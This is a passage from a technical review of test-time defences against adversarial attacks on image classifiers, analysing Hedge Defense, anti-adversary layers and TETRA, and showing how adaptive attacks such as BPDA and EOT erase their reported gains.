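However, the distance to the decision boundary predicts almost the same result. Each of the 2,908 fooled images started as a correctly labelled image no more than eight levels away. If the second attack has the same budget as the first, it can always change the wrong label by undoing the first attack. It could then have succeeded on all 2,908 images regardless of smoothness, and it failed on only 19. The 5,584 images that kept their right label may have no differently labelled image within that budget. Wu and colleagues don't state the radius of the second attack, and with a smaller radius it might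 not be able to undo the first.

A linear classifier shows how distance alone could account for the other half of the result. The first attack succeeds if the boundary is less than eight levels from the clean image. If the boundary is between eight and sixteen levels away, the first attack fails but the second succeeds. On this reading, 34% of the 8,492 images lie within eight levels of the boundary, another 30% lie between eight and sixteen, and 36% lie further away. These proportions are unremarkable and can arise without any difference in smoothness between the true and false classes.

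The 1,928 returns are also less surprising than they look. The second attack is only meant to change the wrong label, and a random pick from the nine other classes would be the true class 11% of the time. Two thirds is much higher, but the image came from the true class, which will often still be the closest competitor. For the other third of the images that changed label (961), the attack reached a different wrong class more readily than the true one, even though the clean image was within reach if the radii were equal.

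### Random noise and a steeper false class

Even if the false class is steeper, it doesn't follow that random noise will hurt it. Where the logits are nearly linear, the earlier result for a linear classifier applies, and the lead changes by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\frac{\varepsilon_d}{\sqrt{3}}\,\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_j\|_2$$

Swapping the two gradients doesn't change how often noise restores the true label. Suppose the truck logit leads the ship logit by 0.02, and noise moves one of them with a standard deviation of 0.02 while leaving the other alone. The ship label returns in 16% of draws, whichever logit moves. A steeper false class makes returns more common only by increasing how much the gap between the logits moves, and a steeper true class would do the same.

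The third step of the argument can therefore apply to a perturbation that someone computes to push in a particular direction, but for random noise it needs curvature. On a network smooth enough to have second derivatives, noise changes a logit on average by about

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k(x'+u)\big]-z_k(x')\approx\frac{\varepsilon_d^2}{6}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 z_k}{\partial x_i^2}$$

If an attack has left the image near a sharp peak of the truck logit, this sum is negative and noise lowers the logit on average. The ship logit may curve less there and barely change. This version of the argument depends on how quickly the slopes change rather than how steep they are, and it is consistent with the bulging mislabelled regions that would explain return rates above one half.

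The near-linear losses that Qin and colleagues found don't rule this out. In the earlier equal-weights example, noise changes the lead with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so an average shift of only 0.005 towards the true class would raise the return rate at the boundary from 50% to 60%. They measured departures from linearity of around 0.1 in the loss, which is more than enough to allow such a shift. However, those were the worst departures within the budget, and the departures under random noise would usually be smaller.

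But the return rates are the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial training created the advantage for the true class. FAB's recovered share was by far the furthest above one half on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and among the adversarially trained networks, the excess was largest on the less robust ones. Adversarial training seems to reduce the asymmetry that lets random noise undo the attack.

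The computed defence worked better than random noise on the adversarially trained networks but no better on the ordinary one, so it may still depend on something that adversarial training creates. This is the best evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim, though it doesn't show that smoothness of the true class is the cause.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

An experiment using only repeated runs of the network could determine whether random noise undoes adversarial examples because of distance or because of a local advantage for the true class.

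1. Collect adversarial examples from several attacks and keep all of them, whether or not noise restores the label.
2. Record the true logit and the logit of the false class that the network predicts.
3. Add fresh noise 1,000 times and record both logits each time.
4. Compare the average lead under noise with the lead before noise, and check which logit moved.
5. Repeat this on images just inside the correct region, matched by the size of their lead relative to its standard deviation under noise.

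If distance from a flat boundary fully explains the effect, noise doesn't change the average lead. The return rate then depends only on the lead and its standard deviation, and matched images on the two sides of the boundary cross it equally often. If the false class sits on a sharper peak, noise shifts the average lead towards the true class, mainly by lowering the false logit, and wrong labels change more often than matched right ones. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a thousand noise draws would estimate the average lead to within about 0.0006, which is precise enough to detect the shift of 0.005 discussed above.

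Running the same test on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one network would show whether adversarial training causes the shift. The computed defence needs another comparison because it can use slopes as well as curvature. This would involve estimating the constants of both logits at each adversarial example before applying the defence, then grouping the examples by their distance past the boundary. If the true class's smoothness matters, examples in the same group should recover more often when the gap between their constants is larger.

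## Perturbations computed to restore the right label

Random noise doesn't use the network's gradients, but a defender has access to them and could use them to compute a change to the incoming image, much as an attacker does. However, the defender doesn't know the true label or whether anyone has attacked the image. Hedge Defense, which Wu and colleagues built on their finding about noise, therefore raises the loss of every class at once. They expected the loss to rise more for the false classes than for the true one. They named the method after hedge funds, which hold opposing investments to limit the risk of any single one.

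### How Hedge Defense works

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments the defensive radius ε_d is 8/255, and the procedure is as follows.

1. Add uniform noise of radius ε_d to the incoming image x′.
2. Run the network and compute the cross-entropy loss ten times, treating a different class as the true one each time. Add up the ten losses.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by four levels in the direction that raises the sum.
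4. Clip any value that is now more than ε_d from its value in x′ back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved 20 times, then classify the result.

The first step, used alone, is the noise defence from the earlier sections. The remaining steps are PGD with a different loss, and the number and size of the steps match those of the PGD attack in the same experiments. A prediction therefore takes about as much computation as an attack.

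With C classes, the summed loss is

$$S(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\log p_c(x)=C\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,p(x)\big)+C\log C$$

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the probability 1/C, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. (Wu and colleagues print a smaller constant at the end, but the constant doesn't affect where the maximum lies.) Maximising S therefore means finding the image within the defensive radius whose predicted probabilities are furthest from uniform. For ten classes, S is 23.0 when all the probabilities are equal, and 40.6 when one class has 90% and the others share the rest.

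This objective doesn't use the true class, so a confident prediction of "truck" scores as high as an equally confident prediction of "ship". Wu and colleagues suggest that attacks tend to leave the network unsure, and that moving its predictions away from the uniform distribution restores the more confident predictions typical of clean images.

### Gains under static attacks

The table shows results for the strongest CIFAR-10 network in their tests, the largest one by Gowal and co-authors. The last column gives the recovered share, as defined earlier, for Hedge Defense.

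| Attack | No defence | Noise | Hedge Defense | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.10% | 90.82% | 90.62% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 69.16% | 69.34% | 71.43% | 10% |
| AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% | 26% |
| C&W | 67.48% | 71.35% | 78.42% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 71.23% | 75.65% | 79.64% | 42% |
| Square | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% | 60% |
| RayS | 72.03% | 79.23% | 82.03% | 52% |
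| FAB | 66.70% | 78.82% | 82.28% | 64% |
| Worst of all nine | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% | 10% |

Hedge Defense beats noise against every attack, and by the widest margin against C&W. The headline gain of 6.5 points under AutoAttack shrinks to about 2.5 points in the worst case. Plain PGD becomes the most damaging single attack once the defence is in place, although it was weaker than AutoAttack before. (As before, the clean images in AutoAttack's output flatter its row.)

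Still, Hedge Defense's worst-case gain is real, unlike the gain from noise. It raised worst-case accuracy on all 23 distinct RobustBench networks, by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

Accuracy on clean images usually falls only a little, but the change varies by network. The strongest network loses 0.5 points and the TRADES network loses 0.9. The largest loss among the 23 networks is 2.8 points, and six networks gain up to 0.8 points.

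The results carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the strongest network's accuracy rose from 37.29% to 45.00% under AutoAttack and from 37.26% to 39.78% in the worst case, while its clean accuracy fell by half a point. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used two networks trained with a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and attacked them with up to 100 PGD steps and ten restarts. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 33.18% to 38.54% on the deeper network and by about 4.5 points on the shallower one.

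The defence's exact settings don't matter much. Against C&W on the TRADES network, it levelled off after a few steps, and every radius from 4/255 to 32/255 gave a clear improvement. The number of correct labels it spoiled depended mainly on the defensive radius, and the number it restored grew with the attacker's budget.

### The one-dimensional model

Wu and colleagues explain the gains with a model in which an "image" is a single number x. The true class is +1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Each class has a score, and the higher score decides the label:

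$$f_{+1}(x)=\begin{cases}k_t x & x>0\\ k_f x & x<0\end{cases}\qquad f_{-1}(x)=\begin{cases}-k_f x & x>0\\ -k_t x & x<0\end{cases}$$

The slope of the true class's score is always k_t (up to sign), and that of the false class's score is k_f. The model's assumption that k_f is much larger than k_t represents the claim that adversarial training makes the true class's score smoother.

The attacker can move x by ε towards zero, and the model excludes points so close to zero that no classifier could protect them. The learned classifier's score for class +1 is too low by ζ(k_t + k_f), with ζ smaller than ε, which moves its decision boundary from 0 to ζ. The classifier still labels every clean point correctly, but the attacker can now make it mislabel points between ε and ε + ζ.

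With k_t = 1, k_f = 10, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.3, a clean point at 1.2 has scores of −2.1 for class +1 and −12 for class −1, so it is classified correctly. The attack moves it to 0.2, where the scores are −3.1 and −2, and it is misclassified. The defender then moves the point to lower the sum of the two scores. On this side of zero, the sum has a slope of 1 − 10 = −9, so lowering it means moving right. With a radius of 1, the point returns to 1.2 and is classified correctly again.

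The defence works only if the false class is steeper. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if k_t were larger than k_f, the sum would slope the other way and the defence would push the point further into error. They use this case to explain why the defence occasionally changes a correct label to a wrong one.

The defence's success here depends equally on a less visible assumption. The learned boundary is at 0.3, but the slopes of the learned scores still switch at 0, where the true boundary lies, so the defence can recover the right label from the slopes. In a real network, the slopes are not guaranteed to switch at the true boundary.

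### What the real objective pushes on

The model also lowers raw scores, whereas Hedge Defense raises softmax losses. The difference turns out to matter a great deal. The analysis from here to the end of the next subsection is not in the paper, but it needs only the definition of the softmax function. Differentiating S with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla S=\sum_{k=1}^{C}(C\,p_k-1)\,\nabla z_k$$

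so each step pushes up the logit of every class with a probability above 1/C and pushes down all the others.

With two classes, y (true) and j (false), and the lead g = z_y − z_j, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla S=(p_y-p_j)\,\nabla g$$

At a misclassified image p_y is smaller than p_j, so a small step that raises S lowers g and moves the image further into error, however steep either logit is. In the numerical example, the lead of class +1 is 11(x − 0.3) at every x, because only the sum of the two slopes enters it. At x = 0.2 the lead is −1.1 and class +1 has a probability of 25%. Raising the summed softmax loss moves the point left, away from the boundary at 0.3, and a radius of 1 takes it to −0.8, where the lead is −12.1. On the same scores, the model's version of the defence instead restores the point's correct label.

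The result is less discouraging with ten classes. Suppose that after an attack the classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 to the false class, truck, and 0.40 to the true class, ship, with the other eight classes sharing the remaining 0.15 equally. The weights are then 3.5 for truck, 3.0 for ship and about −0.81 for each of the others. Hedge Defense therefore raises both leading logits, with slightly more weight on the wrong one.

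Splitting the sum shows where these weights come from.

| Losses the defence raises | Push on the truck logit | Push on the ship logit |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and ship | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| The other eight classes | +3.60 | +3.20 |
| Total | +3.50 | +3.00 |

The defender's attacks on truck and ship nearly cancel, because raising one class's loss lowers the other's. Attacking the other eight classes, which were never likely predictions, has almost all of the effect, and it raises the scores of both truck and ship. The method was meant to work differently, with ship holding up better than truck when the defender attacked both equally.

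### Where the gains could come from

If only two classes matter and the boundary between them is flat, the random start determines the final label. If the noise moves the image back across the boundary, the 20 steps move it further into the true class. Otherwise, they move it further into the false one. Hedge Defense would then restore exactly as many labels as noise alone.

The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network behaves this way: the two defences are within 0.31 points of each other on all nine attacks. An ordinary network is usually confident, so one or two classes hold nearly all the probability. After PGD the true class presumably has almost none, in which case the defence pushes its logit down, and accuracy stays at zero.

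On adversarially trained networks, the computed steps improve on noise, for example by 11 points on the TRADES network after C&W and by 3 points in the worst case. This is most likely because the true logit has more room to rise. If the gradients of the truck and ship logits are perpendicular, a small step along ∇S raises each logit in proportion to its weight times its squared slope. With weights of 3.5 for truck and 3.0 for ship, ship gains on truck only if its logit is at least 8% steeper, though signed steps and overlapping gradients change that figure. The condition is the reverse of the one in the one-dimensional model because the defence raises both logits, which favours the steeper one.

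The steps are also too long for the slopes at the starting point to determine where the search ends. When the two radii are equal, the original image is always within the defender's radius. In the example, S is 33.5 at the attacked image. If the network gave the clean image a 90% probability of being a ship, S would be 40.6 there, so a search that increases S could well end near it. The search could also end at an image that the network labels "truck" with equal confidence. The outcome depends on the network. An attacked photograph of a ship still looks like a ship, so if adversarial training ties the logits to visible content, "ship" should often be easier to reach than "truck". Recording the ship and truck logits over the 20 steps would show whether this happens.

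Two side experiments fit this account. Wu and colleagues got similar gains by raising the loss of one randomly drawn class at each step instead of the sum. In the ten-class example, eight draws out of ten would pick a class other than the two leading ones, and each of those steps raises both leaders. They also reversed the defence, lowering the summed loss S of clean images. Raising S normally strengthens the right answer on a correctly classified image, so lowering it should do harm. This attack needs no label, and it cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%, but the TRADES network's only from 84.92% to 79.97%.

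Part of the gain might come from label leakage rather than recovery. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes this artefact in work on defences for models like CLIP. An untargeted attack moves an image away from its true class even when the network mislabelled the clean image, so the perturbation encodes the direction of the true class. A defence that reverses the perturbation can then produce a correct label that the network didn't give the clean image. This could inflate Hedge Defense's results after PGD or C&W. It can't explain the 8-point gain under AutoAttack on the TRADES network if AutoAttack ran with its default settings, because it then doesn't perturb images that the network already misclassifies.

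### Reinforcing the current prediction

In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence that explicitly does what Hedge Defense does in the two-class case. Their anti-adversary layer changes the image to lower the loss for the label that the network currently predicts. It starts from the image without adding noise and takes two signed steps of 0.15 (about 38 brightness levels) each. The algorithm sets no separate limit on the total change.

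The reported gains are much larger than those of Hedge Defense. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by an average of 19 points across five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On one of these, trained with a method called AWP, it rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. The average gain on two CIFAR-100 networks was 11 points. Clean accuracy fell by a point on one of the CIFAR-100 networks and hardly changed on the other six networks.

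These gains can't come from restoring labels. If an attacked image has the wrong label, the layer makes the network more confident in that label. An image that fools the bare network therefore also fools the protected one, as Alfarra and colleagues concede. They call the bare network's robust accuracy a lower bound for the protected network's, but by the same reasoning it is also an upper bound. The extra 19 points must arise because they ran AutoAttack against the network and layer together, and its search missed adversarial examples that exist. The tests of Hedge Defense, by contrast, used static attacks.

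The layer is better suited to defending against an attacker who can only query the protected system. Alfarra and colleagues analyse SimBA, an attack that tries a step of size ε in a random direction, then the opposite step, and keeps whichever raises the loss. If the layer moves the image back along the same direction by (1 − c)ε, each step moves the image by only cε. For small steps the attack then needs up to about 1/c times as many queries, and if the layer cancels the whole step, the attack never progresses. Real layers have no access to the attacker's direction, but the layer also helped in experiments. Against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 4.8% accuracy after 10,000 queries per image without the layer and 72.7% with it.

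They also compared the layer with SND, a defence that adds small random noise to each input. On the AWP network, SND lowered clean accuracy from 88.25% to 70.03% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 27.04%. The drop in clean accuracy conflicts with the measurements in earlier sections, where Wu and colleagues added uniform noise of 8/255 to clean images for the same network and accuracy fell by only 0.34 points. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.018, larger than the 0.01 that Alfarra and colleagues chose for SND. The two results can't both be right unless Alfarra and colleagues used far more noise on this network or their implementation differed in some other way.

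### Transforming the image towards each class

The defence by Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, which they call TETRA, tests every label in turn. For each class i it looks for a small change δ that makes the network predict i, by minimising

$$-\log p_i(x'+\delta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

over 30 gradient steps. The weight γ keeps the change small. TETRA then picks the class that needed the shortest change, so it never uses the network's ordinary prediction. A faster version, FETRA, tries only the classes that the network ranks highest.

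The method relies on a property that Blau and colleagues call perceptually aligned gradients. On an adversarially trained network, following the gradient towards a class adds features that people recognise as belonging to it. In one of their examples, which turns a lorikeet into a toucan, the change appears mainly on the wing. An attacked image of a ship should need less change to look more like a ship than to look like a truck.

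With two classes and a flat boundary, the shortest change would always lead to the class the network already predicts, so TETRA could never correct a mistake. It can correct one only if reaching the true class takes a smaller change than reaching the false class the network currently predicts. The same kind of advantage would also explain Hedge Defense's gains.

The next table compares the defences on what appear to be the same two networks by Gowal and colleagues. DRQ is an earlier test-time method that examines how robust the decision regions around an image are. All the attacks are static. The undefended figures come from Blau and colleagues. Wu and colleagues measured slightly higher ones under AutoAttack (66.16% and 37.29%).

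| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.09% | 65.88% | 69.15% | 36.90% |
| DRQ | 90.77% | 71.00% | 69.12% | 43.96% |
| Hedge Defense | 90.62% | 72.66% | 68.67% | 45.00% |
| TETRA | 88.18% | 72.02% | 59.83% | 44.66% |
| FETRA, top 10 classes | – | – | 62.47% | 46.09% |

These methods have similar gains under AutoAttack, which suggests that they exploit much the same weakness in the attacked images. TETRA loses much more clean accuracy than the others, three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100.

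TETRA works best against attacks that the network was not trained against. On the same CIFAR-10 network, trained for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, it raised accuracy from 25.95% to 40.30% against ℓ∞ attacks at 16/255, and from 27.21% to 49.21% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. On ImageNet, where trying all 1,000 classes takes too long, FETRA with the top 20 classes raised one network's accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 37.80% to 48.44%, but cut its clean accuracy from 68.41% to 60.44%. Even on CIFAR-10, a prediction with TETRA took between 23 and 127 times as long as an ordinary one.

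On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, TETRA restored only about 1% of the labels. Hedge Defense still benefits from its noisy start on such a network, whereas TETRA has no random component. The computed part of both defences helps only after adversarial training. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes the true class easier to reach from an attacked image, though that could happen without the true class being smoother.

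### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on test-time perturbations has largely moved to models like CLIP, for which *FPT-Noise* (2025) proposes another counterattack. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAL, a two-stage method for ordinary classifiers. REAL first changes the image to raise the entropy of the prediction, making the network less certain, which is the opposite of what Hedge Defense does. It then changes the image again to lower the entropy.

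The first stage is there because Ma and colleagues found that networks misclassify attacked images with high confidence. Across several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, higher loss generally went with lower entropy. Wu and colleagues assumed instead that attacks leave the network unsure. Both can be right for different attacks, since DeepFool stops beside the decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied, while PGD continues past it. The difference matters for Hedge Defense because, on CIFAR-10, it lowers the true class's logit whenever that class has a probability below 10%.

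Raising the entropy brings the class probabilities closer to equal, which doesn't show which class was right. REAL gets that information from a second task, such as reconstructing the image, which the network learned alongside classification. Both stages also reduce the loss on this task, assuming that an image which suits one task suits the other. Because the network has to learn the second task too, developers can't simply add REAL to an existing classifier, as they can with Hedge Defense or TETRA.

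Lao and colleagues average a network's features over slightly shifted copies of the image, without any optimisation at test time. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks: from 44.11% to 49.78% with basic adversarial training, from 44.27% to 50.72% with a variant called MART, and from 46.81% to 54.02% with TRADES. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on each.

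The TRADES gain looks too large because the accuracy it starts from is too low. RobustBench and Wu and colleagues both measured about 53.1% under AutoAttack for a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy, 84.92%. If it is the same network, 54.02% is an improvement of only about one point. Lao and colleagues also ran an ensemble of attacks, under which the undefended network scored 53.38%, close to those measurements, and their method raised it to 56.28%.

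## Whether the effect survives an attacker who expects it

Wu and colleagues relied almost entirely on static attacks, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know can search for different images, and a defence is only worth relying on if it still helps against such an attacker.

### A defended network is a new classifier

If f is the network and T is whatever the defender does to an incoming image, the classifier in use is F(x) = f(T(x)). Its adversarial examples are the images within the attack budget that F mislabels, and an image that fools f may not be one of them. A static test, which replays images that fool f against F, measures how well they transfer from one classifier to another, and poor transfer is weak evidence of robustness. For example, PGD images made against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reduce accuracy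 by 14 points less on an independently trained copy. Under a static test, replacing the network with that copy would therefore appear to be a defence that adds 14 points of accuracy.

If T adds random noise u, the attacker wants an image with the lowest possible fragility φ:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\;\phi(x+\delta)$$

An attacker who expects the noise has to find an image that the network mislabels along with most of the noisy copies around it. Wu and colleagues point out that this can be harder than finding a single mislabelled image. But noise barely raised accuracy after PGD or AutoAttack, and an attacker who plans for it will do at least as well as those attacks. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets a new draw of noise each time.

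### Finding gradients through a defence

An attacker who wants to run PGD on F needs its gradient, which many defences mask. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three causes:

- The defence contains a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding (shattered gradients).
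- The defence is random, so the gradient from a single run is partly noise (stochastic gradients).
- The defence runs a network many times in sequence, and the derivative through the whole chain shrinks to nothing or blows up (vanishing or exploding gradients).

For random defences, they use expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws m noise vectors, computes a gradient for each, and steps in the mean direction:

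$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\theta,x+u,y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+u_i,y)$$

The random part of the estimate shrinks in proportion to √m, so ten draws reduce it to about a third.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with no usable derivative. In its simplest form, the attacker runs the defence T on an image x to get z = T(x), computes the gradient of the loss at z, and uses it to update x as if T had left the image unchanged. This works when T changes the image only a little. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but the average direction is good enough for it to succeed.

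Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept its claimed robustness against the attacks.

Two of the seven defences resemble those in this report. One randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

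The other, PixelDefend, searches near the incoming image for one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, much as Hedge Defense searches for an image with a more confident prediction. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained network, and BPDA reduced this to 9%. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

Athalye and colleagues therefore ask that every new defence be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. The attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw. A defence doesn't count as robust if it only makes attacks slower.

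### The defence-aware test of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues tried two attacks that take Hedge Defense into account. In the first, they added one step of the defence after each step of the attack. This made the attack much weaker, and accuracy rose above 80%. They concluded that a defence should never interfere with the attacking stage of an evaluation, and used this to justify their static tests. But a failed adaptive attack isn't evidence for the defence, because the attacker will use something else.

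The second attempt was a form of BPDA. At each step, the attack ran all of Hedge Defense on the current image, computed the gradient of the true class's loss at the resulting image, and used that gradient to update the undefended image. The test used one CIFAR-10 network, RST, which Carmon and co-authors had trained with extra unlabelled images.

| PGD attack computed against | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with Hedge Defense |
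|---|---|---|
| The bare network | 63.17% | 66.38% |
| The network with Hedge Defense | 67.08% | 65.78% |

Wu and colleagues compare 65.78% with 63.17% and conclude that a gain of 2.6 points survives. However, the worst case over their nine static attacks had already lowered the defended network's accuracy to 63.10%, so the defence-aware attack was far from the strongest available. It still found images, those in the second row, on which adding Hedge Defense lowers accuracy by 1.3 points.

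The attack had at least two weaknesses. It drew fresh noise once per step and didn't average over several draws, even though Hedge Defense starts from a random point. It also used plain PGD on cross-entropy. Without the defence, AutoAttack's targeted APGD variant lowers this network's accuracy three points more than plain PGD does.

They also left out a second-order term, which describes how the defence's own steps change when the incoming image changes, reporting that it was extremely small and took a lot of computation. In the published algorithm, the term should be zero almost everywhere, because each defensive step depends only on the signs of a gradient, and a tiny change to the image leaves those signs unchanged. Larger changes do flip signs and can redirect the defence's search, but derivatives don't capture this effect. Omitting the term therefore loses nothing that an exact derivative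 would have supplied, but the attack still has no information about which changes to the image will redirect the search.

### Did the static tests hide obfuscated gradients?

Wu and colleagues argue that neither noise nor Hedge Defense obscures gradients. They checked for five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed and report finding none. On the TRADES network with Hedge Defense, for instance, one-step FGSM left 68.21% accuracy and PGD left 58.99%, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be when gradients are not obscured. Both attacks also lowered accuracy more than the gradient-free attacks RayS and Square, which left 73.94% and 74.71%.

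The figures for PGD, RayS and Square come from attacks on the bare network, so these comparisons don't test the defended classifier. Nobody suspected the bare network's gradients of being unreliable. RayS and Square were bound to look weak in this test because they stop at or near the bare network's decision boundary. To look for hidden adversarial examples, both attacks would have to query the network with the defence in place.

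Hedge Defense also fits the definitions of obfuscated gradients better than Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It starts from random noise, uses signs, and feeds the result of each of its 20 steps into the next. They accept only that missing derivatives could be a problem, and cite the BPDA test above in response.

They report that AutoAttack's version of EOT did not change the results for random noise alone, but they give no figures. This is plausible because, if the logits are nearly linear around an image, every noisy copy has almost the same gradient, and averaging the gradients adds little.

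### Independent tests of Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer

Croce and colleagues studied nine defences that run an iterative procedure at test time, including Hedge Defense, and found that none significantly improved on the best static networks. They attacked Hedge Defense with APGD, targeting five false classes in turn with 50 steps each. They used BPDA to approximate gradients through the defence, averaging over four random starts at every step. To save time, they ran only five defensive steps while computing the attack, then tested the finished images against the full 20.

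The table shows their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The last column counts an image as correct only if the defended network withstood both the static and the adaptive attack.

| Network | No defence | Hedge Defense, static attack | Hedge Defense, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon (RST) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

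The defence gains 3 to 9 points of accuracy against the static attack, but the adaptive attack removes essentially all of that gain. On RST, the network Wu and colleagues used for their own defence-aware test, accuracy fell to 59.2% instead of 65.78%. The stronger loss, the five targets and the averaging could each have contributed to the difference.

Croce and colleagues could have made an error in rebuilding the defence, but a serious one is unlikely because their static result for the Gowal network is close to the 65.70% that Wu and colleagues had reported as their worst case. The two-point loss on that network is a difference of 20 images, so it is weak evidence. But a better attack could lower the defended accuracies further.

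The attack needed about 6,000 gradient computations per image (five targets, 50 steps, four random starts and six gradients per start), 24 times as many as the same attack on the bare network. The defence slowed the defender by a larger factor, making every ordinary prediction take 46 times as long.

The anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues, which strengthens whatever label the network already predicts, was easier to defeat. Croce and colleagues used ordinary APGD to generate adversarial images against the AWP network without the layer, then tested the same images with the layer added. Accuracy was 63.7% in both cases, whereas Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2% with the layer. Croce and colleagues also ran RayS against the protected network with 10,000 queries per image. RayS uses only the predicted labels, so the layer's inflated confidence doesn't affect it, and accuracy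 was 66.6% with or without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried a label-only attack and measured 86.0% with and without the layer. This was so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0% that the attack had probably not run properly or for long enough.

### The other defences in the study

Seven other defences had mixed results. The next table omits one that Croce and colleagues tested at a smaller budget. The slowdown is the time for one prediction relative to the network alone.

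| What the defence does at test time | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy in the new tests | Bare network | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that a second network expects in images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
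| Takes one learned purification step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes predictions agree on two altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first three ran on adversarially trained networks, and all made their networks slightly worse. The last three started from networks with little or no robustness and added some robustness, but even the best result is far below what adversarial training achieves without any test-time procedure.

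The best of those three defences also provides the most favourable evidence for noise. It adds much stronger noise than Wu and colleagues did, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and averages its predictions over ten noisy runs. It still classified a third of the images correctly under an attack that averaged 200 random draws at each of its ten steps. The generative model accounts for much of that accuracy, so the result doesn't apply to noise alone. In the third defence in the table, randomness seems to have helped a little, since fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.

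Croce and colleagues still consider test-time procedures a promising line of research. RobustBench can't show whether such defences have improved since, because its rules exclude models that use randomness or optimise at test time. The recent evidence for CLIP agrees with the 2022 study. The attack that Kim and Um designed in 2026 almost completely defeated Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack.

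### Is there a theoretical case for randomness?

Wu and colleagues also rely on a theorem in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) that is narrower than they suggest. They cite it as proof that uniform noise is the best defence against a strong attacker when the defender can't tailor the perturbation to the image.

In the game, an attacker and a defender each add a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε to the same image. They move simultaneously, and each knows the other's strategy. The attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image. The defender must use the same perturbation v for all images, or draw v at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on the image. There are two classes, the network classifies every unperturbed image correctly, and its decision boundary is flat within 2ε of each one.

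Under these assumptions, the attacker's best move is to push the image straight towards the boundary by the full ε, whatever the defender does. For each shift v, some share of the images keep their label under this attack. Pal and Vidal's optimal defence draws v uniformly from the shifts for which this share is highest. That set depends on the network and the images, and is usually much smaller than the whole ball of allowed shifts. Pal and Vidal also show that always using a single shift from the set works equally well, so the theorem doesn't require randomness.

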